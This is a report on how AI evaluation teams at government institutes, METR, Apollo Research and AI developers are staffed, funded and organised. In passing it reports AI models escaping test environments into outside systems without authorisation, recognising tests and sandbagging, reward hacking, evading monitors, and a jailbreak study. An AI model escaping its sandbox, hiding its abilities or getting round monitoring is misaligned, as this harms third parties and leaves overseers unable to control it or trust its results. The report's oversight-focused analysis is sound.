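# How AI evaluation teams are staffed at government institutes, independent evaluators and AI companies

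## The organisations and the jobs in a model evaluation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, governments, independent groups and developers have built teams to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. These structured tests are called evaluations. Teams run some evaluations before a model's public release (pre-deployment evaluations) and others on models already in use, including those that only the developer's staff can use. The organisations that run evaluations are accountable to different people and hire under different rules, but they all follow much the same steps.

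### The organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models before and after release and informs officials in Britain and allied countries. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI.

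Its US counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that adopted the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the order.

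It is not entirely clear who controls CAISSI. It reports directly to the NIST Director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026. Twelve days later, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. It also reported that Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. The story relies on unnamed officials, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed it without comment from either side.

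METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded mostly by donations. It began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and announced its separation and new name on 4 December 2023. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free model access. UK AISI is one of its funders, so two of the organisations compared here are not fully independent of each other.

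Apollo Research, which specialises in "scheming" (an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), is an independent evaluator with investors and a product to sell. It should no longer be classed with METR as a nonprofit, and older descriptions of it are out of date. Apollo launched publicly in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that gives a project a legal home. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Apollo now describes that change as complete. Investors led by the firm 50Y financed a product arm that builds monitoring tools for AI coding agents, while philanthropy still supports the governance work and some of the research. One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who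 is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. In January, the older nonprofit entity still had money to spend, and Apollo had not decided what would happen to that entity.

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. Anthropic's best-known in-house team is the Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). It works on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company moved the team in March 2026 into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. But a recruitment advert from the same year, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*,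 places the team in the Policy organisation. The two sources may describe different months, and neither places the team among the people who train the models. The Frontier Red Team does not do all of the company's evaluation work. For example, the Engineering team produced Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. An advert on OpenAI's careers site in August 2026, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, still described the team's work as measuring capabilities, keeping safeguards on track and maintaining the Preparedness Framework, the document that sets the company's risk levels. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI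 folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. Nobody seems to dispute that reorganisation. The team's work has clearly continued, since OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under the same framework in September, but an outsider should ask who now does that work before relying on the team's name.

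Google DeepMind spreads the work over several groups with "Frontier Safety" in their titles. The closest to evaluation is Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, whose duties are listed in a job-board copy of Google DeepMind's advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026). A separate post covers loss of control, and a Frontier Safety Mitigation team inside Gemini Safety builds the defences, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*. All these structures may soon change again. Developers that signed an accord with President Trump in September have promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

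### The roles

A research scientist chooses the questions, designs the experiments and is responsible for the conclusions. A research engineer builds and runs the systems the experiments depend on. Security staff protect the evaluator's secrets and stop the model being tested from accessing anything it should not. A domain expert knows a field of risk, such as virology or network intrusion, and usually has little training in machine learning. A policy liaison manages agreements with developers and governments, turns findings into advice for officials, or does both. Operations staff recruit test subjects, pay contractors and manage the schedule.

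Job titles are a poor guide to who does which job. METR lists its technical people as "Technical Staff", and nearly all of Apollo's are "Member of Technical Staff". Anthropic advertises one red-team post as "Research Engineer / Scientist". Google DeepMind advertises for engineers and scientists separately, but the first duty of its risk-assessment engineer is to drive novel research, which elsewhere would be a scientist's job. The definitions above are therefore based on what a person mainly does.

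### One campaign from access to briefing

An outside evaluator might want to know whether an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems. Its evaluation campaign, a time-limited round of tests on one model, begins with a negotiation. The policy liaison agrees with the developer which version of the model the team will get, how long the team will have it, which safeguards will be switched off, and what the team may publish. A research scientist has to take part in the negotiation, because only someone who knows the experiment can tell which terms would ruin it.

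METR ran a larger exercise, a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator will struggle to make such a statement if it leaves publication terms until the end.

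A team without a capable negotiator tends to accept whatever access it is offered, and may then carefully test the wrong thing. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants evaluators to have deeper access, but the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

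Next the team chooses the threat. "Can it hack?" is too vague to test, so the team needs a threat model, which names an attacker, a target and the steps between them. The team can then identify the step where the AI's help would matter most. OpenAI has had a separate job for this, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which involves maintaining threat models for biological, cyber and other misuse, and working with the technical evaluators so that their tests cover the severe risks. Elsewhere a research scientist and a domain expert do this together. Without the domain expert, the team is likely to test whatever is easiest to score. A model may then do well on textbook hacking puzzles without being tested on the step where real attackers fail, which might be staying unnoticed inside a network for weeks.

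Building the tasks takes two kinds of knowledge, and one person seldom has both. When METR offered a bounty for new tasks in December 2023, it asked separately for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. Anthropic's guide divides the work similarly. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, technical researchers work out how to sample and score the answers, and domain experts say which risks are realistic and what a good answer looks like. The guide's example of a task that fails without domain experts is about suicide. If the test counts refusals, a model that refuses every question on the subject scores perfectly, even though it fails to direct a person in crisis to human help. Technical researchers are needed too, because the same questions can yield different results when the test-maker switches from multiple choice to open answers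 or just reorders the options.

Then research engineers and security staff set up the isolated computers on which the model will run. In cyber evaluations, this step has the best-documented failures. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests, where it found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the model did so from inside a third party's test environment or while interacting with one. These cases suggest that an evaluator needs its own staff to check that the environment is isolated, even when a contractor built it. They also suggest that somebody needs to watch the runs as they happen, since Anthropic found the cases only in a retrospective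 review. Anthropic has since suspended many evaluations that give models internet access and now monitors web-search tests in real time.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds a developer's unreleased model has more to lose than such a key.

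Once the environment is ready, the team tries to get the model to show its full ability through better prompts, added tools or further training. This work, called elicitation, is done by scientists and engineers with long experience of making models work. Without them, the model scores low and the reader takes the low score as a sign of safety, with no way to tell from the score alone that this is a mistake.

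The problem has grown harder because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models had in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). So the team needs someone to read what the model wrote during the test, as well as its score. This work is slow and easy to cut when the release date is near.

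A score also needs a human baseline. If the model finishes a task in an hour, the decision-maker will want to know whether a skilled person needs two hours or two weeks. A scientist designs the comparison, a domain expert judges who counts as skilled, and operations staff find and pay the participants. Asking experts for an estimate is a risky substitute for this work, because they can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In METR's randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with early-2025 AI tools but believed that the tools were speeding them up, according to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The trial concerned one setting and tools that are now old, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's models. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work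 from AI, and it warns readers to be sceptical of the magnitude.

A research scientist, ideally one with solid statistics, analyses the results. Evaluators often use a second AI model to grade the first model's answers. In its guide, Anthropic tells evaluators to check such graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. The domain expert is therefore still needed after the tasks are written. Without that check, the team may be measuring the grader's errors. A team that ignores statistical uncertainty may also announce that one model is safer than another because of a difference that would disappear if it ran the test again.

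Writing the report takes longer than newcomers expect. METR's assessment window for the four-company pilot lasted four weeks and closed on 16 March 2026, but the report came out nine weeks later, on 19 May. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases until he resigned in early October 2026. A specialist may write the report, but the research scientist must still sign off each claim. When nobody is in charge of the text, the test settings tend to go unrecorded, and other teams then can't reproduce the result.

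Last, someone briefs the decision-makers. Government institutes brief officials, and CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team writes reports, briefings and memos for them. In-house teams brief their company's leaders, who can hold back a product. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened and tested protections. METR also writes for the public. A policy liaison who followed the evaluation from the start can explain that a score came from a model with its safeguards off, or that the human comparison included only a few people. An official who sees only the headline score won't know this, and may mistake a test of raw ability for a forecast of what the released product will do.

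## How large the teams are and how their make-up can be counted

UK AISI is the largest of the outside evaluators, with more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. METR had at least 36 people in November 2026, and Apollo had about the same number in July, but both of those figures include non-technical staff. CAISI's budget would pay for roughly 40 people if all of it went to staff, so the actual number is probably smaller. Published author lists give only a minimum size for in-house teams.

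### The two government institutes

AISI said it had "100+ technical staff" in June 2026. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams but gives no numbers for them, so its total headcount is unknown. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported "roughly 100 employees". Since the technical staff alone exceed 100, the newspaper may have applied the technical figure to everyone. The institute's own figure is the better one for technical staff, though it is round and AISI does not define "technical".

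Official statements also go out of date with no visible sign. The AI Security Institute still claims "over 30 technical staff" on a second page of its website, directly above a news list that runs to February 2026. That figure dates from 2024. Entries in the list show that the institute hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, and that its technical team had passed 30 by 20 May 2024. The team has roughly tripled in the two years since, so anyone relying on the undated figure would understate its size by about two-thirds.

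The institute receives £66m per financial year. Divided among 100 technical staff, for illustration, that is £660,000 each, far more than any of them costs to employ. The New York Times reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000. If all 100 earned that much, their pay would total £14.5m, or 22% of the budget. Employer's pension and tax contributions would raise the share, but most of the budget must still go on other things, such as non-technical staff, computing, contractors and grants. The institute says it can mobilise more than £15m in grants. Even if it spent £15m on grants in a single year, £510,000 per technical employee would remain.

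So dividing this budget by a salary won't show how many researchers it buys. The budget also may not cover everything the institute uses, because the institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5bn. The New York Times also reports £360m of government backing. That is more than five times the annual budget, so it presumably covers several years and can't be compared with another organisation's yearly figure.

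The best dated figure for CAISI is its budget. The centre received $10m in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and puts its funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither description gives a headcount, but readers who need one could ask NIST.

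As a second illustration, if each employee costs roughly $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and administration, $10m pays for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The $250,000 is an assumption, but METR's spending suggests that it isn't too high. METR spent $8.2m in 2024, according to the tax filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A 2025 job advert, METR's *Operations Lead*, described a team of about 25. If METR was already that size in 2024, it spent about $330,000 per person, even though developers gave it free access to models. At that rate, CAISI could afford about 30 people.

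The ceiling applies only to people CAISI pays. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal hiring. A guest researcher whose university or company pays their salary would do evaluation work without appearing in the budget or in a count of federal employees.

A team this small also changes quickly. The reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House would remove at least 7% of a 40-person staff, and presumably a larger share of its experience. ABC News also reports other departures and rapid turnover among directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Even an accurate headcount from early 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to what the centre could do by November.

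Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law and provide $20m a year. The House science committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100m but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, FedScoop reports, Obernolte repeated that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that the centre would benefit from more resources but did not endorse a figure.

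At $250,000 a person, $20m would pay for 80 people and $100m for 400, again with nothing left for computing. A comparison with UK AISI gives a more realistic idea of what $100m would pay for. UK AISI's £66m is about $88m at the exchange rate The New York Times used, so $100m would give CAISSI a slightly larger budget. If CAISSI divided the money between staff and other costs as UK AISI does, it could support a little over 110 technical staff. The bill's $20m would support about 23, fewer than METR has now.

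### The independent evaluators

METR has grown since late 2023, when it published an advert describing an engineering team of three. By 2025 the whole organisation had about 25 people. On 24 November 2026, its team page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff.

METR also has profiles of two leaders, Beth Barnes (founder and chief executive) and Chris Painter (president), and two policy staff, Jasmine Dhaliwal and Rox Heston. Adding them to those 32 gives a minimum of 36, because there may be others in both groups. Anyone counting profiles needs to check them first, since a profile can stay up after the person leaves. METR still has one for Michael Chen, for example, with a note that he is no longer affiliated.

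Team pages are the best public evidence of who works somewhere, but they show only who is listed on a given day. On 22 November, METR listed 27 technical staff and six in operations. Two days later, the page had two fewer technical names and one more in operations. The two people may have left, or METR may have moved them to another heading. Either way, a difference of two or three people between organisations of this size means very little.

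Apollo's growth is easier to follow because it publishes updates. Apollo Research (2024) reported in December 2024 that it had hired five full-time staff in the previous six months. A recruitment advert from mid-2026, Apollo Research's *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, put the team at about 35 people and mentioned a target of growing by at least 50%. The full team list in Apollo Research's *About Apollo* had 36 names in July 2026, not counting four board members and advisers.

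If Apollo has met its target, it now has more than 50 people. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives reason to expect at least some growth. It said that three people worked in the new San Francisco office, that Apollo wanted ten or more there by the end of the year, and that it would open a Washington office in June. But the July figure is still the latest headcount based on named staff.

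### In-house teams

Author lists are the easiest evidence to find on the companies' own evaluators. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy and attempts at self-preservation, and each published its findings. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), lists eight authors.

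Eight people therefore contributed enough to one evaluation to be named as authors, but this doesn't show how large Anthropic's evaluation team was. Some of the eight may have spent most of the year on other research, while engineers who maintained the test systems may have received no credit. Colleagues who evaluated Anthropic's own models for cyber or biological risks would be named on other papers, or on none if the company kept the results internal. Counting authors across a year's publications would produce a longer list, but it would still mix people who evaluate models full time with people who helped for a week.

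A company's accounts, job adverts and team names don't reliably show how many people work on evaluations. The accounts rarely separate evaluation from other research spending, the adverts describe vacancies rather than existing staff, and the companies reorganise too often for team names to help. Anyone judging an in-house team should ask the company how many people spent most of their time on evaluations in the last quarter, and how many more it brought in for the latest release. The second number matters because a small permanent team inside a large developer can borrow engineers in a way that METR or Apollo can't.

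### Staff by role at METR and Apollo

Only METR's and Apollo's team lists allow a count by role. The table uses the organisations' own headings and titles. METR's shares are upper limits because its total of 36 is a minimum that may leave out some leaders or policy staff, and a larger total would lower the shares.

| Group | METR, 24 November 2026 | METR share | Apollo, July 2026 | Apollo share |
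|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 25 | at most 69% | 27 | 75% |
| Operations | 7 | at most 19% | 3 | 8% |
| Policy or governance | at least 2 | unknown | 3 | 8% |
| Leadership | at least 2 | unknown | 3 | 8% |
| Total | at least 36 | | 36 | 100% (rounded) |

Most staff at Apollo and METR do technical work, but one in four at Apollo and at least three in ten at METR do not. If a founder budgets only for researchers and engineers, those staff will probably have to do the accounts and negotiate the contracts too.

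METR's larger operations staff is the clearest difference between the two. By April 2026, METR was advertising for a director of operations to manage about five people across legal work, finance, IT, recruitment and other administration. Apollo's recruitment advert describes a smaller group, made up of a chief operating officer, a finance manager, a generalist and the person who wrote the advert. This matches the table, which lists the chief operating officer under leadership and the other three under operations. Because the advert and the table come from separate sources, their agreement is some evidence that the Apollo count is right.

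Because leaders are counted in their own row, the other shares look smaller than they are. One of Apollo's three chief officers leads governance, so four of its 36 people, or 11%, work mainly on governance. The same is true of operations once the chief operating officer is included. At METR, Painter leads relations with governments and AI companies, which is a policy liaison's job. ProPublica's copy of the 2024 tax filing lists him as "Member Of Policy Staff". Comparing the two years by title alone would suggest that METR had lost a policy employee, when he had been promoted. Titles can also hide part-time work. Wilder Seitz, for instance, is on METR's operations staff but also supports its policy team.

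The table has no rows for security staff or domain experts because neither organisation lists them as separate groups. Apollo does give each person a field of work, and one of those fields is "Infrastructure & Security". The table also leaves out the advisers, research collaborators and "specialist partners" whom METR lists under separate headings, because they aren't staff. If METR gets its biology or cyber expertise from these people, a staff count will understate its expertise in those fields.

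### Why "member of technical staff" defeats comparison

The technical row is the largest and the least informative. Jérémy Scheurer and Rusheb Shah are both "Member of Technical Staff" at Apollo, but Apollo lists Scheurer under science and Shah under infrastructure and security. In this report's terms, Scheurer is probably a research scientist and Shah a research engineer or security specialist. Their shared title hides this difference, even though losing one would cause quite different problems in an evaluation campaign from losing the other.

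Job adverts can recover some of the distinction, because employers have to tell applicants what they would do. Apollo Research's recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum had one entry for research scientists and engineers and another for an "Evals Engineer", who would run evaluation campaigns. METR advertised one stream of technical work as focused much more on research execution and software engineering than on research science. Once hired, all these people may be listed under the same title, so old adverts can reveal more about their roles than the current team page.

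Federal job titles cause the opposite problem. When NIST advertised for an AI research scientist to work at CAISI, the formal title was "IT Specialist". A search of federal employment records for scientists would miss that post, and a reader who saw the title might mistake it for IT support.

When technical staff share a title, it is also unclear how many of them evaluate models. In its May 2026 update, Apollo said evaluations had become its second research priority, after the study of how scheming arises. Other staff work on its commercial monitoring product. An unknown number of the 27 technical staff therefore do little or no evaluation.

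A better measure is how many people one piece of work occupies. In November 2026, Apollo Research described a pilot at OpenAI that took six evaluators four months and covered training, evaluations and internal deployment. Six people are more than a fifth of the technical staff Apollo had in July. If they worked on the pilot full time, an evaluator of Apollo's size would have to give up nearly all its other technical work to run four such projects at once. Someone choosing an evaluator should therefore ask how many suitable people are free in the months before the model's release.

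### Making a count that others can check

Anyone counting a team should first fix a date and save a copy of the team page, since METR's page changed within two days. The count should start with employees. Guest researchers, staff on loan and long-term contractors can do the same work, so they should go in a separate column. Board members and advisers should be left out unless they take part in evaluations.

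The next step is to assign each person a role based on their main task. Profiles, past job adverts and author lists can help, in roughly that order. If they don't show the role clearly, "technical, role unknown" is a better entry than a guess. Most technical staff at METR and Apollo would probably start in that category, and a short email to each organisation would reduce the number of unknowns more than further searching.

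A job advert shows that an employer wants to fill a gap or expand, but not whether anyone already does the job. When Apollo advertised for a compliance manager, it may have had no compliance staff, or one person with too much work. The useful number in an advert is often in the paragraph about the employer, which is where the figures of 25 for METR and 35 for Apollo come from. But recruiters reuse that paragraph and job boards keep old copies online, so the number may be older than the advert's date.

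The resulting headcount can be checked against the organisation's accounts. METR's 2024 filing shows $1.1m in executive pay and $3.0m in other salaries, together about half its spending. A headcount that implied a payroll twice that size would need an explanation. But the filing covers a year that ended almost two years ago. It also records about $458,000 that related organisations paid to six of METR's leaders and staff, so the salary figures understate what its people cost that year. The full version of the US form gives the number of people employed during the year, but that includes both people who left in January and people who joined in December, so it will usually exceed the number at work on any given day.

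## Working from the mandate to the team structure

A mandate sets out what an evaluation team must find out, for whom, and with what power to act on the answer. A founder can hire for a mandate like "Tell ministers within three weeks whether a new model makes ransomware attacks easier", but "Test frontier models for danger" is too vague. For the ransomware mandate, the team will need people who know how ransomware gangs work, test systems that are ready before the model arrives, and someone who can explain the result to a minister. If the team could also block a release, it would need lawyers and an appeals procedure, because a developer would fight a ban much harder than a briefing.

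None of the outside evaluators compared here can block a release. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and no one in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. METR and Apollo are private organizations. These evaluators' team structures therefore depend mainly on the questions they ask and the people they answer to.

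### UK AISI

AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI so that they can keep the public safe. It names seven research areas as examples of its work. The table pairs each area with an example of a decision that a minister might make after seeing the results. These example decisions do not come from AISI.

| Research area | What AISI asks | A decision the answer could inform |
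|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyberattacks? | Whether to warn hospitals and utilities |
| Safeguards | How well do current protections prevent misuse? | Whether to press a developer for repairs before release |
| Alignment | How reliably do systems behave as intended? | Which government work to entrust to AI |
| Control | How can people oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned? | What supervision departments must provide |
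| Autonomy | Can systems do AI research, copy themselves or evade control? | Whether to prepare emergency plans with allies |
| Human influence | How could systems change people's views or reduce their autonomy? | What to tell election and media regulators |
| Societal resilience | How can society cope as critical sectors adopt AI? | Which services need a fallback without AI |

In several of these areas AISI works on remedies as well as measurement. For example, it wants to improve alignment as well as find out how reliable today's systems are. This fits its duty to inform ministers, since a minister who hears about a danger will ask what to do about it. But doing both makes staffing harder, because a researcher who has spent a year on a better way to supervise AI agents can't easily drop the project for a three-week evaluation campaign. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can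 do both, but a team of ten should probably leave remedies to others.

One area on the list may occupy several teams or only part of one, so the list doesn't show how the teams are divided. AISI offers the areas only as examples, so the absence of chemical and biological weapons doesn't show that it ignores them.

The duty to inform ministers is easier to see in the rest of the organisation, where AISI has separate policy and strategy teams. Their members include people with experience in the Prime Minister's office and the national security community. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so a finding can reach the top of government quickly. This creates a risk, because someone who helps direct the testing also advises a politician who may want a particular result.

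Developers are a second audience. AISI says that working closely with them lets it support their safety decisions, and Transformer reports that AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. A developer's engineers need the exact steps that broke a safeguard, while a minister needs to know how serious the weakness is and whether the developer has fixed it. The researchers who test safeguards therefore have to write two different reports, or work with someone who can write the one for ministers.

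### CAISSI

CAISSI's mandate gives more weight to American industry and to competition with China. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must test for cyber, biological and chemical risks and help industry develop voluntary standards. The mandate also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign systems and looking for hidden backdoors in them. CAISSI also represents American interests abroad against regulation the government considers burdensome.

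The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, added more specific work. It recommends over 90 federal actions, more than 25 of which name NIST (NIST, 2026). The plan gives CAISI seventeen tasks, which NIST groups under six subjects. CAISI also has six teams, but they do not match the subjects one to one, so the table pairs each subject with the team whose listed duties fit it best.

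| Subject of the tasks | Closest team | What that team does |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | Applied Systems | Tests AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should |
| Coordination between agencies | No single team | Several teams work with government experts |
| Voluntary standards | Partnerships | Drafts guidelines, manages agreements and works with standards bodies |
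| Security research | Agent Security | Attacks AI agents to find weaknesses, such as hijacking by outsiders |
| National security evaluations | Cyber; Chem/Bio | Build, run and interpret tests of dangerous abilities |
| Global competition | Frontier Assessment | Compares American and foreign systems and briefs officials |

CAISSI has no team for coordinating with other agencies, although the job is large. In March, it chaired a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. The other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Coordination involves finding out what each agency knows, deciding who may see which results and settling disagreements. This work presumably falls to the director's office, and the director has changed repeatedly this year.

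The assessments of Chinese models show that a specific task can require unusual skills. The Action Plan calls for research on whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and for publication of the results "as appropriate". In September 2025, NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models did. When NIST used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

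Any competent safeguards team could run the jailbreaking test. Scoring the narratives also requires someone who knows Chinese politics well enough to tell a party line from a genuinely disputed fact. Without that person, the score would partly measure the evaluator's assumptions.

CAISI also presents its results in a way that suits questions about competition. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the overall abilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. An official can conclude that Z.ai was about six months behind American companies overall and four months behind in cyber. A police force would probably rather know which crimes the model makes easier, and a comparison with another model helps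 only indirectly with that.

CAISSI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. It could start without an agreement because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files needed to run it. Working that fast also requires evaluation systems that are ready in advance. The Frontier Assessment team's duties include building them, so some of its engineers have to work on shared systems between campaigns.

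Developing voluntary standards is slower work. CAISI released draft guidelines on how to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, and asked for public comments by the end of March. A separate request for information about the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions. Staff have to read the submissions, decide which objections are sound and redraft the text. An evaluator with a standards mandate should budget for this work separately, or it will take researchers away from testing.

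The mandate also tells CAISSI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which helps to explain why none of its six teams has alignment or human influence as its main subject. CAISSI still does some work on models that disobey. Its Agent Security team studies reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

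### METR

METR has no minister or agency to set its tasks, so it has been able to choose a narrower subject. It concentrates on how well AI systems can work on their own and how much they could speed up AI research. It also studies behaviour that would undermine its tests, such as deliberate underperformance. If AI systems could do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities might arrive faster than evaluators expect, and a model that can hide its abilities could keep evaluators from noticing.

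METR measures models' abilities partly by their "time horizon", which expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the time they take a skilled person. It has compared the trend in time horizons across nine benchmarks, in fields from mathematics to self-driving. It also studies AI research by surveying technical workers about how much AI tools already help them.

METR's work on misbehaviour includes a dataset of cases in which models cheated or underperformed, and a prototype test of monitoring. The test measures how well a monitor can catch an AI agent working on a side task, and how well the agent can avoid being caught. METR's engineers support this research with Hawk, an open-source platform for running large numbers of evaluations, which they built on UK AISI's tool Inspect. A small evaluator can save a lot of engineering time by building on Inspect too.

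METR's staff list has no separate group of domain experts, probably because the risks it studies are in machine-learning research, where its technical staff already work. A founder who copied this structure for a mandate on biological weapons might have nobody on the team who could judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

METR's work has also shifted toward examining what companies do. Its website lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. Nine of the eleven from 2025 tested particular models, but only two of the seven from 2026 did, covering GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the other five, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's own risk reports, tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and produced its report on four developers. The numbers are small, and a long report counts the same as a short review.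 Still, this kind of work needs people who can find the weak step in a written argument and question a company's staff about it, skills that running a benchmark doesn't teach.

METR's rule against payment for risk assessments means a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee after a critical report. It also means METR has to raise money from donors before it can expand its team, whereas a paid auditor can hire when a large contract arrives.

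METR still depends on developers' goodwill despite the rule. METR classes 19 of the 22 assessments as partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three, done without company involvement, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether. This doesn't show that METR has softened a finding, but an evaluator that refuses money should still ask how much of its work it could continue if its largest partner withdrew access.

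### Apollo

Until May 2026, Apollo Research concentrated on evaluating scheming, for example by giving a model a reason to deceive its supervisors and watching whether it did. It now gives priority to the "Science of Scheming", its name for the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. Apollo argues that evaluations of today's models can suggest hypotheses but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

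Apollo wants to know whether future models will develop misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It suspects that reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks may push models towards subtle deception and rule-breaking. It also expects models to get better at recognising when people are watching. Training might then reward a model for looking well behaved under supervision, even though it could behave differently elsewhere. Apollo says this is easier to study than it was a year ago because researchers now have naturally occurring examples.

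An evaluator can test a finished model through its ordinary interface, but a researcher studying how scheming arises needs to follow a model through training or train one under controlled conditions. For this agenda, Apollo therefore needs more people who have trained models with reinforcement learning, and more computing power for them. It still runs evaluation campaigns, which it describes as central to the agenda. Researchers need to see several frontier models to tell a general pattern from a quirk of one system.

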